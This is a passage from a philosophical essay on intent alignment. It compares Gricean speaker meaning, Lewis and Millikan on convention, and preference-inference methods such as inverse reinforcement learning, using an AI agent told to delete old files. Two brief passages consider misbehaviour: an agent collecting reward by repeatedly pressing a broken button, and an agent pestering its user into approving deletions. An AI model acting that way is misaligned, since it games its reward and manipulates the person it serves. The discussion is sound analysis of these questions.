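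Grice held that only a speaker's primary intention determines what the speaker means. If you tell a man something in order to get him to act, the action you hope for is not part of what you meant. Dana wants the files cleared so that her computer will run faster, and she wants to stay out of legal trouble, but neither aim is part of what she meant. An agent that kept the folder to protect her from legal trouble might be doing what she *wants*, but Grice's analysis would not support the claim that this was what she *meant*. Intent alignment covers both what she wants and what she meant, which can call for different actions.

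### Hidden intentions

Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, argued that Grice's conditions for meaning something were not sufficient. In his example, S arranges convincing-looking evidence for some claim while A watches. S knows that A is watching, but A doesn't realise that S knows. S expects A to see that the evidence is fake, conclude that S wants him to believe the claim, and believe it for that reason, because he trusts S not to mislead him. All of Grice's conditions hold, but S isn't telling A anything, since A doesn't think that S is trying to communicate with him. Strawson therefore added a condition that S must also intend A to see that S wants him to recognise S's intention to make him believe the claim. He suspected that even this might not be enough.

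Stephen Schiffer, who was then developing Grice's approach, argued in 1972 that adding conditions one by one would never solve the problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of his example, Alice is alone at her piano when Bob comes in. She wants him to leave, so she sings "Moon Over Miami" in a raucous voice that she knows he finds annoying. She intends him to recognise that she wants him to leave, and to leave partly for that reason. But she also intends him to think that she is relying on the noise to drive him out. Schiffer held that this deception prevents her from meaning that he should leave.

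Suppose we add that Alice must intend Bob to recognise what she wants his reason to be. A few days later, she has a friend warn him that she is about to repeat the trick, and then she sings "Tipperary" at him. She now intends him to recognise that she wants her wish to be his reason for leaving, but she also intends him to believe that he has found this out against her will. Schiffer argued that whatever further intention a theorist requires, one can describe a speaker who has that intention but hides it.

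He proposed that the relevant intentions must be *common knowledge*, meaning that the speaker and the audience both know about them, both know that they both know, and so on. Critics object that nobody can know infinitely many things. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people only need to learn something in a way that also tells them that everyone else has learned it. If Dana and a colleague read a message together on one screen, they can work out as many levels of knowing what the other knows as they need, which in practice is very few.

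The exact form of this requirement matters when the audience is an AI agent. If Dana and the agent must *actually* have common knowledge, whether she meant anything depends on whether an AI can know things and whether this one understood her. If the agent completely misunderstood her, she would have meant nothing, so the agent could not be wrong about what she meant. Schiffer's *Expression-Meaning and Vagueness* gives a version that avoids this problem by requiring only that the speaker *intend* there to be common knowledge. Dana can then mean something the agent fails to understand.

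Schiffer also dropped the requirement that recognising the speaker's intention be part of the audience's reason for responding as the speaker intends. If Rachel asks for an acquaintance's name and Roger says "Rose", the name alone may jog her memory, but Roger still means that the woman's name is Rose. On Schiffer's account, the speaker relies on some feature of the utterance from which the audience can infer what the speaker means, usually the meaning of the sentence. Schiffer notes that you could try to tell your child that it is snowing by impersonating a snowflake, but it is much easier to say "It's snowing". This still leaves open how those words came to have their meaning.

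### Two signals and sixteen pairs of strategies

In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis explained how signals with no meaning of their own could acquire one by convention. Suppose Dana and the agent have no words in common. She wants some folders gone and others kept, and she can put a red or green tag on each. The agent sees only the tag and can delete the folder or keep it. Dana and the agent both do best when the agent deletes exactly the folders she wants gone.

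Dana has four possible strategies for choosing tags, and the agent has four for responding to them, so there are 16 pairs. If she wants half of the folders gone, the agent handles the following shares correctly:

| Dana's strategy | Delete red, keep green | Keep red, delete green | Always delete | Always keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for gone, green for kept | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Green for gone, red for kept | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
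| Always red | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always green | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Lewis called the two pairs that score 100% *signalling systems*. Red means "delete" in one and green means "delete" in the other, and nothing about the colours makes either system better. Once Dana and the agent have settled on one, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the arrangement tends to last.

The same is true of four pairs in which the tags convey nothing. If Dana always uses red and the agent always deletes, neither can do better by changing alone, even though they want the same outcome. So a common interest doesn't guarantee that people will communicate. They also need something that leads them to expect the same system, such as an agreement or a precedent.

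### Lewis on what it takes to speak a language

Lewis thought that whole languages work in much the same way. He treated a language L as an abstract pairing of sentences with meanings, of which there are infinitely many, nearly all unused. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present this as a way to reconcile the idea that a language is a formal object with the idea that it is something people do. What makes L the language of a particular population is a convention of being truthful and trusting in L. Being truthful means trying never to utter sentences that are not true in L, and being trusting means believing what others say in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his conditions, such a convention exists when:

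1. everyone is truthful and trusting in L;
2. everyone believes that the others are;
3. this belief gives each person a good reason to be so too;
4. people prefer that everyone conform, rather than everyone but one;
5. some other language would have served as well;
6. all of this is common knowledge.

In 1969, Lewis's account of linguistic convention required only truthfulness. He added trust in 1975, and Schwarz, in *Language Use Without Trust*, asks whether he had a good reason to. Instructions may provide one. Dana's sentence is not true when she writes it, and the agent's action brings about what it describes. A natural extension of the convention is that speakers give an instruction only when they want someone to carry it out, and hearers carry it out. An account that covered only the speaker's side would miss what distinguishes an instruction from a remark.

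*Lewis on languages and language* (2009) credits Lewis as one of the few people who have tried to explain what makes an interpretation of a population's language the right one. His explanation does not rely on an unexplained notion of what words are supposed to mean, but it requires speakers to have many beliefs and preferences about one another, which already have content.

### Millikan: words that survive

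In Millikan's theory of linguistic convention, a convention is a pattern that people copy from each other and that spreads largely through precedent, not because it is better than the alternatives. The theory does not require speakers to reason about one another. A convention need not be common. Handing out cigars when a baby is born is a convention, though few people do it.

Words and grammatical forms survive when both speakers and hearers gain from them often enough. The imperative, for example, stays in use because hearers sometimes do what speakers ask and tend to get something in return, such as pay or goodwill. Speakers would stop giving instructions if hearers never complied, and hearers would stop complying if it always harmed them. The imperative's function is therefore to get the hearer to comply, and an instruction's satisfaction condition is what compliance would bring about.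 This holds even if most instructions fail, as with the beavers' splashes.

Brian Skyrms later studied Lewis's games without assuming that the players are rational. In his models, strategies spread through a population according to how well they do, and signalling systems can emerge among creatures that have no beliefs about each other. This makes Millikan's approach more plausible for animals and young children. It may also suit AI agents, because an agent can respond to imperatives in the way that has kept them in use without having beliefs about what everyone in the language community believes.

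Lewis and Millikan would probably agree that "the shared drive" in Dana's sentence refers to the shared drive, even if she typed those words by mistake. On both theories, the meaning of her sentence doesn't depend on what she had in mind, so she can express herself badly. But the agent can't learn from either theory that she meant her own drive, so an account of speaker meaning is still necessary.

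Philosophers disagree about whether intentions or conventions come first. Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue that the most basic intention to mean something presupposes conventional meaning. Simons (2016), in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, replies that evidence from how children learn language supports Grice's view that intentions are more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets the developmental evidence differently, placing the full exchange of intentions that Grice described later than exposure to speech. Dana is an adult who has long had both intentions and a language, so the order matters more for the theory than for the agent.

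### How a listener might work out a speaker's intention

Grice thought that hearers judge a speaker's intentions much as they judge other intentions. They assume normal usage unless they have a reason not to, and they consider what the speaker is trying to achieve. If a man at a fire calls for a "pump", for example, they infer that he does not want a bicycle pump. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman modeled this kind of reasoning mathematically in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), and their approach is now known as the *rational speech act* model.

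Suppose a speaker can use only one word to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. A listener who went only by the literal meaning of "blue" would give each blue object a 50% probability. In the model, the listener also considers how an informative speaker would choose words. The speaker gives a word a weight of 1 if it fits one object and 1/2 if it fits two, then chooses among the words that fit the intended object in proportion to their weights.

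- For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so the speaker says "blue" with probability 1/2.
- For the blue circle, "blue" has weight 1/2 and "circle" has weight 1, so the speaker says "blue" with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

If the listener starts with no reason to expect one object more than another, Bayes' rule gives

P(blue square | "blue") = (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.

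The listener should put 60% probability on the blue square and 40% on the blue circle, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle".

Frank and Goodman asked people online to divide a stake of money among objects like these, and reported that the model closely fitted the bets without adjusting any free parameters. Les Sikos and colleagues tested this result in three further experiments in *Reevaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2021). The model again fitted well, but no better than a simpler one in which listeners used only the literal meaning of the word and how likely a speaker was to refer to each object. Speakers tended to choose informative words, but listeners rarely took this into account. The two models differ by only ten percentage points in the example above, so a good overall fit could hide the difference. However, these were brief games with strangers,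 and people who know each other may reason about each other more.

An agent could use the same method with Dana. If she had meant every file over five years old, or files that nobody needs, she could have said so. The agent would weigh the extra words each phrasing would have needed against how likely she was to want each thing. But the modeller has to supply the possible meanings and their probabilities. The model describes how to guess which meaning Dana had in mind, and assumes that there is a fact about which one she did.

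### Does the cooperative principle describe hearers or instruct them?

Grice based implicature on the Cooperative Principle, which begins "Make your conversational contribution such as is required". Under his more specific maxims, speakers should give enough information but not too much, try to say what is true, be relevant and be clear. The principle and maxims are phrased as instructions. If they set out how the agent *ought* to interpret Dana, they might bring in the kind of norm that a purely factual target has to avoid.

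The Stanford Encyclopedia interprets Grice's cooperative principle and maxims as precepts that rational people would follow if they were communicating to achieve a shared goal and knew that they shared it. On this reading, the principle is a conditional claim about rational people and doesn't imply that anyone ought to cooperate. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's *relevance theory* is more plainly descriptive, since they offer its main principle as an empirical hypothesis about how people process what they hear. The rational speech act model is also descriptive, and the later experiments count against it as an account of listeners, though they wouldn't count against advice about how to listen.

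A regularity in people's behavior can also be an obligation they have to each other. UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014), a course assignment, quotes Lewis's reply to the objection that truthfulness among decent people is a social contract. He agreed, but saw no reason why it could not also be a convention. His account of what a language means uses only the conditions for a convention, so it does not depend on the obligation.

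Grice's own position is less clear, because he thought everyday psychology specifies how people ought to think as well as how they do. Even so, on his analysis Dana's intentions determine what she meant, and the Cooperative Principle need only help the agent discover them. Suppose Dana remembers the folder and wants it destroyed before the lawyers can use it. An agent that assumed she was being cooperative would wrongly conclude that she intended an exception. It would still have good reason not to delete the folder, but not because deleting it would go against what she meant.

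### Back to the content of thought

Schiffer uses the name *intention-based semantics* for the approach that grew out of Grice's work, and describes it as a two-stage reduction. The first stage defines speaker meaning in terms of intentions and beliefs, and the second defines the meaning of words and sentences in terms of speaker meaning and convention. The reduction is meant to explain how words get their content from thoughts.

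Schiffer came to reject the programme he had helped to build. In *Remnants of Meaning*, Schiffer (1987) concluded that there could be no correct positive theory of what words or mental states represent. He called this the "no-theory theory". Reiland, in *Meanings and Other Things*, describes Schiffer's 2003 book as an attempt to explain linguistic meaning while accepting the pessimistic lessons of the 1987 book.

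Vagueness is one of Schiffer's later reasons. He cannot recall that he, Grice and their colleague Brian Loar ever asked, in twenty years of conversations, whether their theories could safely ignore it. People might call a 27-year-old a "boy" in one conversation and not in another, so the word can't contribute the same property every time. Even a single use doesn't seem to pick out an exact property. If one candidate is being a male human no more than 531,066,240 seconds old (just under 17 years), a limit a tenth of a second higher would do equally well. Schiffer also rejects the suggestion that the word stands for a property that is itself vague. He concludes that, if his arguments are sound, nothing can be the content of a vague expression.

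"Old" is at least as vague as "boy". If Dana meant files more than about five years old, nothing in her intention fixes the cutoff to the second. This is harmless if the folder is eight years old, because the agent only needs to know whether "old" referred to a file's age or to whether anyone still needs it. But Schiffer concludes that there is *no* proposition she meant, not just that its boundaries are unclear. If he is right, the agent cannot aim to match the proposition she had in mind. It could still aim at what all the reasonable ways of making her words precise have in common, but we would then need to explain what makes one of them reasonable.

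Schiffer's objection to theories of implicit reference, as Reiland describes it, also bears on unspoken exceptions. Someone who says "It's raining" usually means that it is raining in a particular place, and can say where if asked. Theorists sometimes claim that speakers also refer implicitly to things they could not specify. Schiffer objects that speakers don't seem to have the intentions this would require. Dana could say at once which shared drive she meant if asked, so she plausibly intended that drive all along. She could probably also say at once whether she wanted to spare files the lawyers need, but she might be deciding this for the first time. Grice noticed something similar when philosophers explain an unclear passage in their own work. He thought their answers were less like memories than decisions about how to take what they had said.

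| Theory | Error | Determinacy | New desires and intentions | Cases never considered | No unreduced normative term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker meaning as intention | Passes | Only as definite as the intention | Passes, if intentions already have content | Depends on the intention | Passes, if "reason" just means a motive |
| Convention of truthfulness and trust | Passes for sentences | Vague words stay vague | Passes for new sentences made from old words | Covers whatever the words cover | Passes |
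| Words that survive through mutual gain | Passes for sentences | Vague words stay vague | Passes for new sentences made from old words | Covers whatever the words cover | Passes, if selection explains function |

These theories don't yet give an agent a purely factual target. The theories of sentence meaning leave out what Dana meant, and the theory of what she meant assumes that her intention already has content. Loar recognized this and hoped to go on to explain the content of thoughts by the roles that physical states play in the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Grice's definitions use the notion of a proposition, which is itself a notion about meaning, so the reduction would be incomplete even if intentions needed no explanation.

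Some philosophers reject the first stage as well. In *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, Devitt (2020) denies both that a speaker's communicative intentions constitute what the speaker means and that an intention to refer determines what a word refers to. The second idea does seem to explain little here. If "the shared drive" refers to a certain drive because Dana intends to refer to it, we still need to explain what makes hers an intention about that drive, which is what the theories of causes, selection and learning were meant to do.

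That division of labour works only if thoughts can get their content without help from language. Jackman argues in *Convention and Language* that Lewis's account requires speakers to be "conceptually autonomous", in a way that conflicts with how we describe the thoughts of people who share a language. Suppose the office's storage policy defines an old file as one that nobody has opened for five years. Dana has never read the definition, but she uses the term as her colleagues do and would accept correction from the policy. We would naturally say that her intention is about old files in the policy's sense. Her thought then gets part of its content from the office's shared language, so an account that explains the language by her thoughts cannot take that content for granted. The agent would have to consult the policy to find out what she intended.

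## Preference inference in machine learning as a theory of content

Grice's analysis explains what Dana meant only if her intention already has a content. Engineers estimate what people want without first explaining what wanting is. In *preference inference*, they do this by fitting a statistical model to a person's choices, corrections, ratings or words. The model combines a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it, with a *planner*, the assumed rule that turns these wants into behaviour, mistakes included. Nobody can observe either part directly, so engineers look for the pair that best fits what the person did.

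One can also read this procedure as a theory of content. On that reading, Dana wants the old files gone if the reward function in the best-fitting pair gives a high number to their being gone. Like the causal theories, this one starts from descriptive facts, here about what she does. But it works from a desire's effects instead of its causes, so it can account for wanting things that have not happened yet.

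### Three methods and one choice rule

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error how to earn the most reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell turned the problem round. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine sees the behaviour and has to find the reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work together with a similar tradition in economics that began in the 1980s. A typical algorithm for learning what drivers want would:

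1. guess how much weight they give to features of a route, such as time, distance and hills;
2. calculate which routes people with those preferences would take, given the planner;
3. compare these with the routes the drivers took, and adjust the weights;
4. repeat until the two match.

In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues used a method of this kind to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, and got nearly 80% of the paths in a test sample right. By 2024, a team working on Google Maps had fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust report that recommendations based on this function improved route quality by 16–24%.

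The second step needs a planner. People don't always choose what they like best, so most modellers use the rule

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)),

where P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, R(a) is its reward, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, all options are equally likely. If β is large, the person almost always picks the best one. For two options, the rule becomes

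P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)])).

When a choice has later consequences, R(a) also has to include the value of what follows.

*Learning from human comparisons* applies the same rule to judgements. A developer might show Dana two clean-up plans, ask which she prefers, fit a reward function that makes her answers likely, and then train a machine on that function. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 because nobody knew how to write a reward function for tasks such as scrambling an egg, and developers have since used it to train chatbots.

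In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a machine are both rewarded according to the person's reward function. Only the person knows what that function is, so the machine does best by treating the person's actions as evidence about it. Dana's agent would start with many possible reward functions, some of which heavily penalize losing a file that somebody needs. It would then weigh the risk of deleting the folder against the nuisance of asking her, much as Christiano thinks an aligned AI should.

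Each method implies an account of what makes it true that Dana wants something. In inverse reinforcement learning, she has a want if it belongs to the pair of reward function and planner that best fits her behaviour, and in learning from comparisons, if it belongs to the pair that best fits her judgements. The designers of an assistance game assume that she has a reward function and don't explain what makes it hers. But the machine can only learn about that function from her behaviour and an assumed planner, so the best-fitting pair again determines what the machine concludes.

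Engineers can use preference inference without accepting it as a theory of content. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the aim is only to copy someone's skill, it doesn't matter whether the inferred preferences are the person's own. It does matter when the aim is to find out what the person wants, as in intent alignment.

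### Charity in the planner's place

Some philosophers hold a similar view of the mind, known as *interpretationism*. On this view, for a person to have a belief or desire is for the best overall interpretation of that person to include it. In 1974, David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what Karl believes, desires and means. He answered that an interpretation should give Karl beliefs and desires that are good reasons for what he does and, by a *principle of charity*, are broadly the ones he ought to have, given his life so far. Donald Davidson applied charity to a speaker of an unknown language, arguing that unless the interpreter assumes most of the speaker's beliefs are true and consistent, nothing the speaker says can be evidence for one translation over another.

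Daniel Dennett's version is the *intentional stance*. As *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarizes it, the interpreter treats something as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it "ought to have", and predicts that it will act on them. The interpreter starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises downwards as the evidence requires. Dennett thinks that how well this strategy predicts a given system is an objective matter, but that there is no further fact about whether the system really has the beliefs.

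In these theories, charity plays the planner's role by connecting what people want with what they do. The choice rule allows Dana to want anything, provided she pursues it with the right degree of reliability, but charity counts against interpretations on which she wants something senseless. The closest equivalent in machine learning is a *prior*, a probability that the modeller gives each reward function before seeing any behaviour.

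Interpretationists also have to work out what a person believes, and engineers often skip that step by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. In the case of the forgotten folder, this means assuming Dana knew that the folder was on the drive and that the lawyers needed it, so her instruction wrongly looks like evidence that she doesn't mind losing it. Dennett's rule of thumb, to credit people with every truth that matters to them and that their experience has made available, would lead to the same mistake. As jbkjr notes, people don't remember everything of that kind. Once an interpreter allows for forgetting, the instruction is hardly any evidence about whether Dana would mind. Rawat and Rust describe models by cognitive scientists that infer false beliefs along with desires, so a machine could allow for forgetting too, but it would then have to estimate three unknowns from the same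 behaviour.

### What a 73% preference leaves open

Suppose Dana often has to choose between two clean-up plans. Plan A deletes every file past a certain age, and plan B deletes only files that nobody needs. She picks A 73% of the time. On the choice rule, β multiplied by the gap in reward, R(A) − R(B), must equal ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27), which is about 1. Many pairs satisfy this:

| Gap in reward, R(A) − R(B) | Reliability, β | What Dana would be like |
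|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She mildly prefers A and is fairly reliable |
| 10 | 0.1 | She strongly prefers A but is very unreliable |
| −1 | −1 | She prefers B and tends to pick what she likes less |

Each pair predicts that she will pick A 73% of the time, so watching her face the same choice another thousand times would not help tell them apart.

Observing other choices helps a little. If Dana also picks A over a third plan, C, 88% of the time, β times that gap is about 2. If β is the same in both cases, the gap between A and C is twice the gap between A and B. But the unit of measurement and the sign of β are still unknown. Dana may rank the plans A, B, C with a positive β, or C, B, A with a negative one.

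The unit does not matter if the agent only has to rank her options, but it does if the agent has to weigh her preference against something else, such as an hour of a colleague's time. The sign always matters, because an agent with the wrong sign would do the opposite of what she wants. Modellers avoid this by requiring β to be positive, which amounts to assuming that people tend to choose what they want. Hardly anyone would object to that assumption, but it does not come from the data.

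Assumptions about β also affect more ordinary judgements. Suppose Dana picks A only 55% of the time in the evenings, so that β times the gap falls to about 0.2. Either she cares a fifth as much about the difference then, or she is a fifth as reliable. Both explanations fit her choices equally well, so most people would rely on what they know about tiredness and say she was tired.

### Means and ends

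A second ambiguity remains even when the modeller knows β. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward function without changing the behaviour it leads to, which they called *potential-based reward shaping*. Let Φ give every state of the world a number, and let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. To the reward for moving from state s to state s′, add

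γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole course of action, Φ takes away at each step what it added at the step before, so the ranking of plans does not change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in this way, no learning method that uses only the behaviour can tell them apart.

Suppose Dana always moves old files to a holding folder and then deletes them from there. Her reward could be 0 for the move and 10 for the deletion, or 4 for the move and 6 for the deletion. Shaping turns the first set of rewards into the second if Φ is 4 when the files are in the holding folder and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The total is 10 either way, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether she values the move for its own sake or only as a means to a clear drive.

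Suppose a software update breaks the button that moves the files. An agent that has learned to assign a reward of 4 to pressing that button could press it ten times and collect 40 without clearing anything. This resembles the problem with the frog, except that here the reward can be assigned to different links in a chain of effects.

### Why the simplest pair is no help

So far the modeller has known the planner, or at least its general form. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered an observer who lacks this knowledge but already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so that no further observation could help. They showed that for any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour.

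Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and found that these pairs are among the simplest:

- Dana wants nothing, and her planner is a list of what she does.
- In every situation, Dana wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
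- In every situation, Dana wants not to do what she does, and she is perfectly irrational.

Each of these programs needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic pair of planner and reward function must produce the same behaviour and also specify how far each of her mistakes takes her from what she wants, which requires a lot of detail. In one experiment, the digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include such differences. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic pair from its reverse, which has the opposite planner and the opposite reward function, because the reverse only needs two extra minus signs.

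The argument about minus signs works in any ordinary programming language, but the claim that realistic pairs are longer than the trivial ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Someone could invent a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest program, but choosing it would amount to assuming the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs what they call "normative assumptions" about planners or rewards. Without such assumptions, whatever the machine does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

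### What one can recover by assuming a planner

Later theorists have mostly assumed a planner and worked out how much of the reward function they can then recover. Skalse and Abate bring together several earlier papers by Skalse and colleagues and give exact answers for the most common planners. The table combines their results with others that Rawat and Rust report.

| Data | Assumptions | What one can recover |
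|---|---|---|
| All behaviour in one environment | Choice rule with positive β; known discounting; accurate beliefs | The ranking of all plans in that environment |
| All behaviour in one environment | The person always chooses optimally | The best plans, but usually not the ranking of the others |
| Behaviour in two sufficiently different environments | The same rewards and planner in both | The reward function, up to a constant |
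| Behaviour in one environment, plus the reward of one option in each situation | Choice rule; known discounting; accurate beliefs | All the other rewards |

The last row needs extra information because there are more rewards to find than behaviour alone can determine. With ten situations and three options in each, there are 30 rewards but only 20 independent choice probabilities, since the three in each situation must add up to 1. Knowing one reward per situation makes up the missing ten. In a 2026 study of people reading serial fiction, for example, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Rawat and Rust report that models of this kind have accurately predicted how people would behave in field experiments, which is better evidence than a good fit to past choices. They also warn that if the reward assumed to be known is wrong, the other rewards will be wrong too,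 but the fit will be no worse.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) gives a similar counting condition for someone who responds to another player's strategy. That person's reward function can't be recovered exactly if the number of options minus one is smaller than the number of features the reward depends on. If Dana can only approve or reject the agent's proposal, and her reward depends on both a file's age and whether anyone needs it, she has two options and two features, which is one option too few. The paper therefore aims for a reward function that leads to nearly the same responses, even if it isn't exactly hers.

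Skalse and Abate also worked out how much it matters if the assumed planner is wrong. A wrong value of β does not affect the ranking of plans, provided that the true value is positive, but any other error can. If only the best plan is needed, the choice rule gives the right answer for anyone who has some chance of picking each option and is most likely to pick the best one. So the rule can find Dana's favourite plan whether she chooses the best option by her own standards 51% or 99% of the time.

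That assumption is surprisingly weak, but people often break it. For example, someone who keeps putting off a job she wants done is most likely to do the wrong thing each day. Skalse and Abate found that even a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred rewards very inaccurate. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong planners led to large errors and more accurate planners reduced them.

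Using the rewards in a new environment is harder still. Suppose deleting a large batch of files has a 50% chance of crashing Dana's computer. If she gets 10 when it doesn't crash and 0 when it does, her average reward is 5, so she behaves the same as if she got 5 either way. But if an update raises the chance of a crash to 90%, the averages become 1 and 5. Skalse and Abate measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much two reward functions disagree. Reward functions that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be 1 apart in the new environment, however slightly it differs from the old one.

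Researchers have found partial remedies. In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot that had learned by imitation, and it failed completely. A robot trained with their method, which is designed to separate rewards from shaping, learned to crawl instead. But the method is guaranteed to recover the true reward only if actions have deterministic results and the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on what the person does. Observing people in several environments also helps, but no number of environments solves Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it comes from not knowing the planner.

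### Is the planner a fact about Dana?

Researchers have justified the same choice rule in different ways. In Rawat and Rust's account, economists assume that people always choose what is best for them at the time, and that choices look random only because the observer can't see all their reasons. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which dates from 2007, treats the randomness as error. Maximum-entropy methods add a reward for being unpredictable, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify as a description of what people care about.

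These stories give the same probabilities for Dana's choices but differ on whether the choices were mistakes. Suppose she picks plan B 27 times out of 100. An agent that substituted plan A would be overriding what she wanted if she had a special reason each time, but helping her if she picked plan B by mistake. Her behaviour and the value of β are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether the agent is aligned with her.

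Sometimes independent evidence is available. In a 2025 study of professional tennis players, Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game. Holding this reward fixed, they could trace poor choices of where to serve to mistaken beliefs. Here the planner looks like an ordinary psychological fact. One could measure Dana's planner the same way, by giving her tasks with an obvious goal and observing her mistakes. But this requires assuming that she wants what the experimenter thinks she wants, and that she makes similar mistakes with her files. Fodor's objection to the teacher in Dretske's account of learning applies here too.

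In other work, the modellers choose the planner themselves. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks a person to repeat a demonstration while attending to features that the first attempt left unclear. The model has a separate β for each feature, high for those the person is attending to and low for the rest. Dana was thinking about old files and not about lawyers, so on this model her instruction would be good evidence of what she wants done about a file's age and weak evidence of what she wants done about needed files. But the researchers chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated human feedback, not by measuring anyone's attention.

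The choice of planner matters even more if an agent can influence the person. Suppose the agent pesters Dana until she approves every deletion. Under one planner-reward pair, she now wants everything deleted and is acting rationally. Under another, she wants what she always wanted, but the pestering has stopped her from acting on it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent uncertain between two such readings could expect to gain by making people easier to satisfy, even if it thought the first reading unlikely, provided that the gain under that reading was large enough.

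### Missing, or only hard to find?

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with the reward function on the "ought" side. That seems mistaken if the reward function stands for what Dana wants, which is a matter of fact even if nobody can deduce it from her behaviour. Their theorem shows that her behaviour doesn't determine what she wants, but it leaves open whether other facts could.

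Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example of such facts. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants the money and is going by the probabilities. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confident play that he must have the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but if she were a computer program, one could check whether the program estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. They add that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a human brain doesn't even have names to go by.

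Theories of causes, selection and learning could help here. If Papineau is right that past selection fixes what desires are for, people can't generally want the opposite of what their desires lead them to bring about, because a mechanism that kept producing frustrated desires would not have lasted. This rules out the reversed pair without treating Dana as rational by definition, and it also rules out the pair on which she wants nothing. But selection, learning and the recombination of concepts may not make her desires determinate enough to settle whether 27 choices were mistakes.

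Interpretationists would answer differently. They hold that if two interpretations of Dana meet every constraint equally well, there is no further fact about which is correct. They too can say that she doesn't secretly want the opposite of what she pursues, because charity excludes the reversed pair. But Lewis and Dennett state their constraints in terms of what a person *ought* to believe and desire. An interpretationist could replace "ought" with an explicit list of standards, and it would then be a factual question which interpretation meets them best, but the interpretationist would still have to explain the choice of standards. Charlie Steiner gives a more concrete version of this worry in a comment on jbkjr's post. He thinks one person can be interpreted in several ways, depending partly on what the observer hopes to get from the interpretation.

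The answer differs from one ambiguity to another. There is probably no fact about the unit in which Dana's preferences are measured, and ranking her options doesn't require one. There does seem to be a fact about their sign, although it can't be inferred from her choices alone. Whether she values a step for its own sake, and whether an odd choice was a mistake, may have an answer in some cases and not in others. Rawat and Rust note that there is still little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

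| Theory | Error | Determinacy | New desires and intentions | Cases never considered | No unreduced normative term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting pair, any planner allowed | Fails: some pairs leave no room for mistakes | Fails | Passes, but with no definite content | Not covered | Passes |
| Best-fitting pair, planner assumed | Passes | Partial: ranks plans in a familiar environment | Needs evidence from other choices | Partial: extrapolates from features | Depends on what justifies the planner |
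| Interpretationism | Passes | Partial: interpretations can tie | Passes | Partial: what it would make sense for her to want | Doubtful: "ought" |

Dana's intention is a difficult case for the statistical methods because she gave this morning's instruction only once, and a probability such as 73% describes many choices. A modeller can treat the instruction as a choice among other things she could have said, as in the rational speech act model, but most of the evidence about what she wants would still come from other days or other people.

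*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about shaping to very general environments and shows that behaviour also does not determine the rewards for situations that never arise. If Dana has never had to decide about a file that lawyers needed, any reward for deleting one is consistent with everything she has done. A modeller can fill the gap by describing files in terms of features, such as age and number of users, and assuming that the same weights apply to every file. The folder then gets a definite score, but whether the score favours deleting it depends on whether the modeller included a feature for files that matter to a court case.

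## Does biological function bring normativity back in?

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring a person's preferences from her behaviour requires normative assumptions. Teleosemantics seemed to replace some of those assumptions with facts, since what Dana's desires are *supposed to* bring about would depend on past selection and learning. But "supposed to" can describe a duty as well as a function, as in "Dana is supposed to keep files that a court may need" and "a heart is supposed to pump blood". If the phrase prescribes something in both sentences, teleosemantics has not explained content in purely factual terms.

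### The charge

A critic can set out the charge of covert normativity in six steps:

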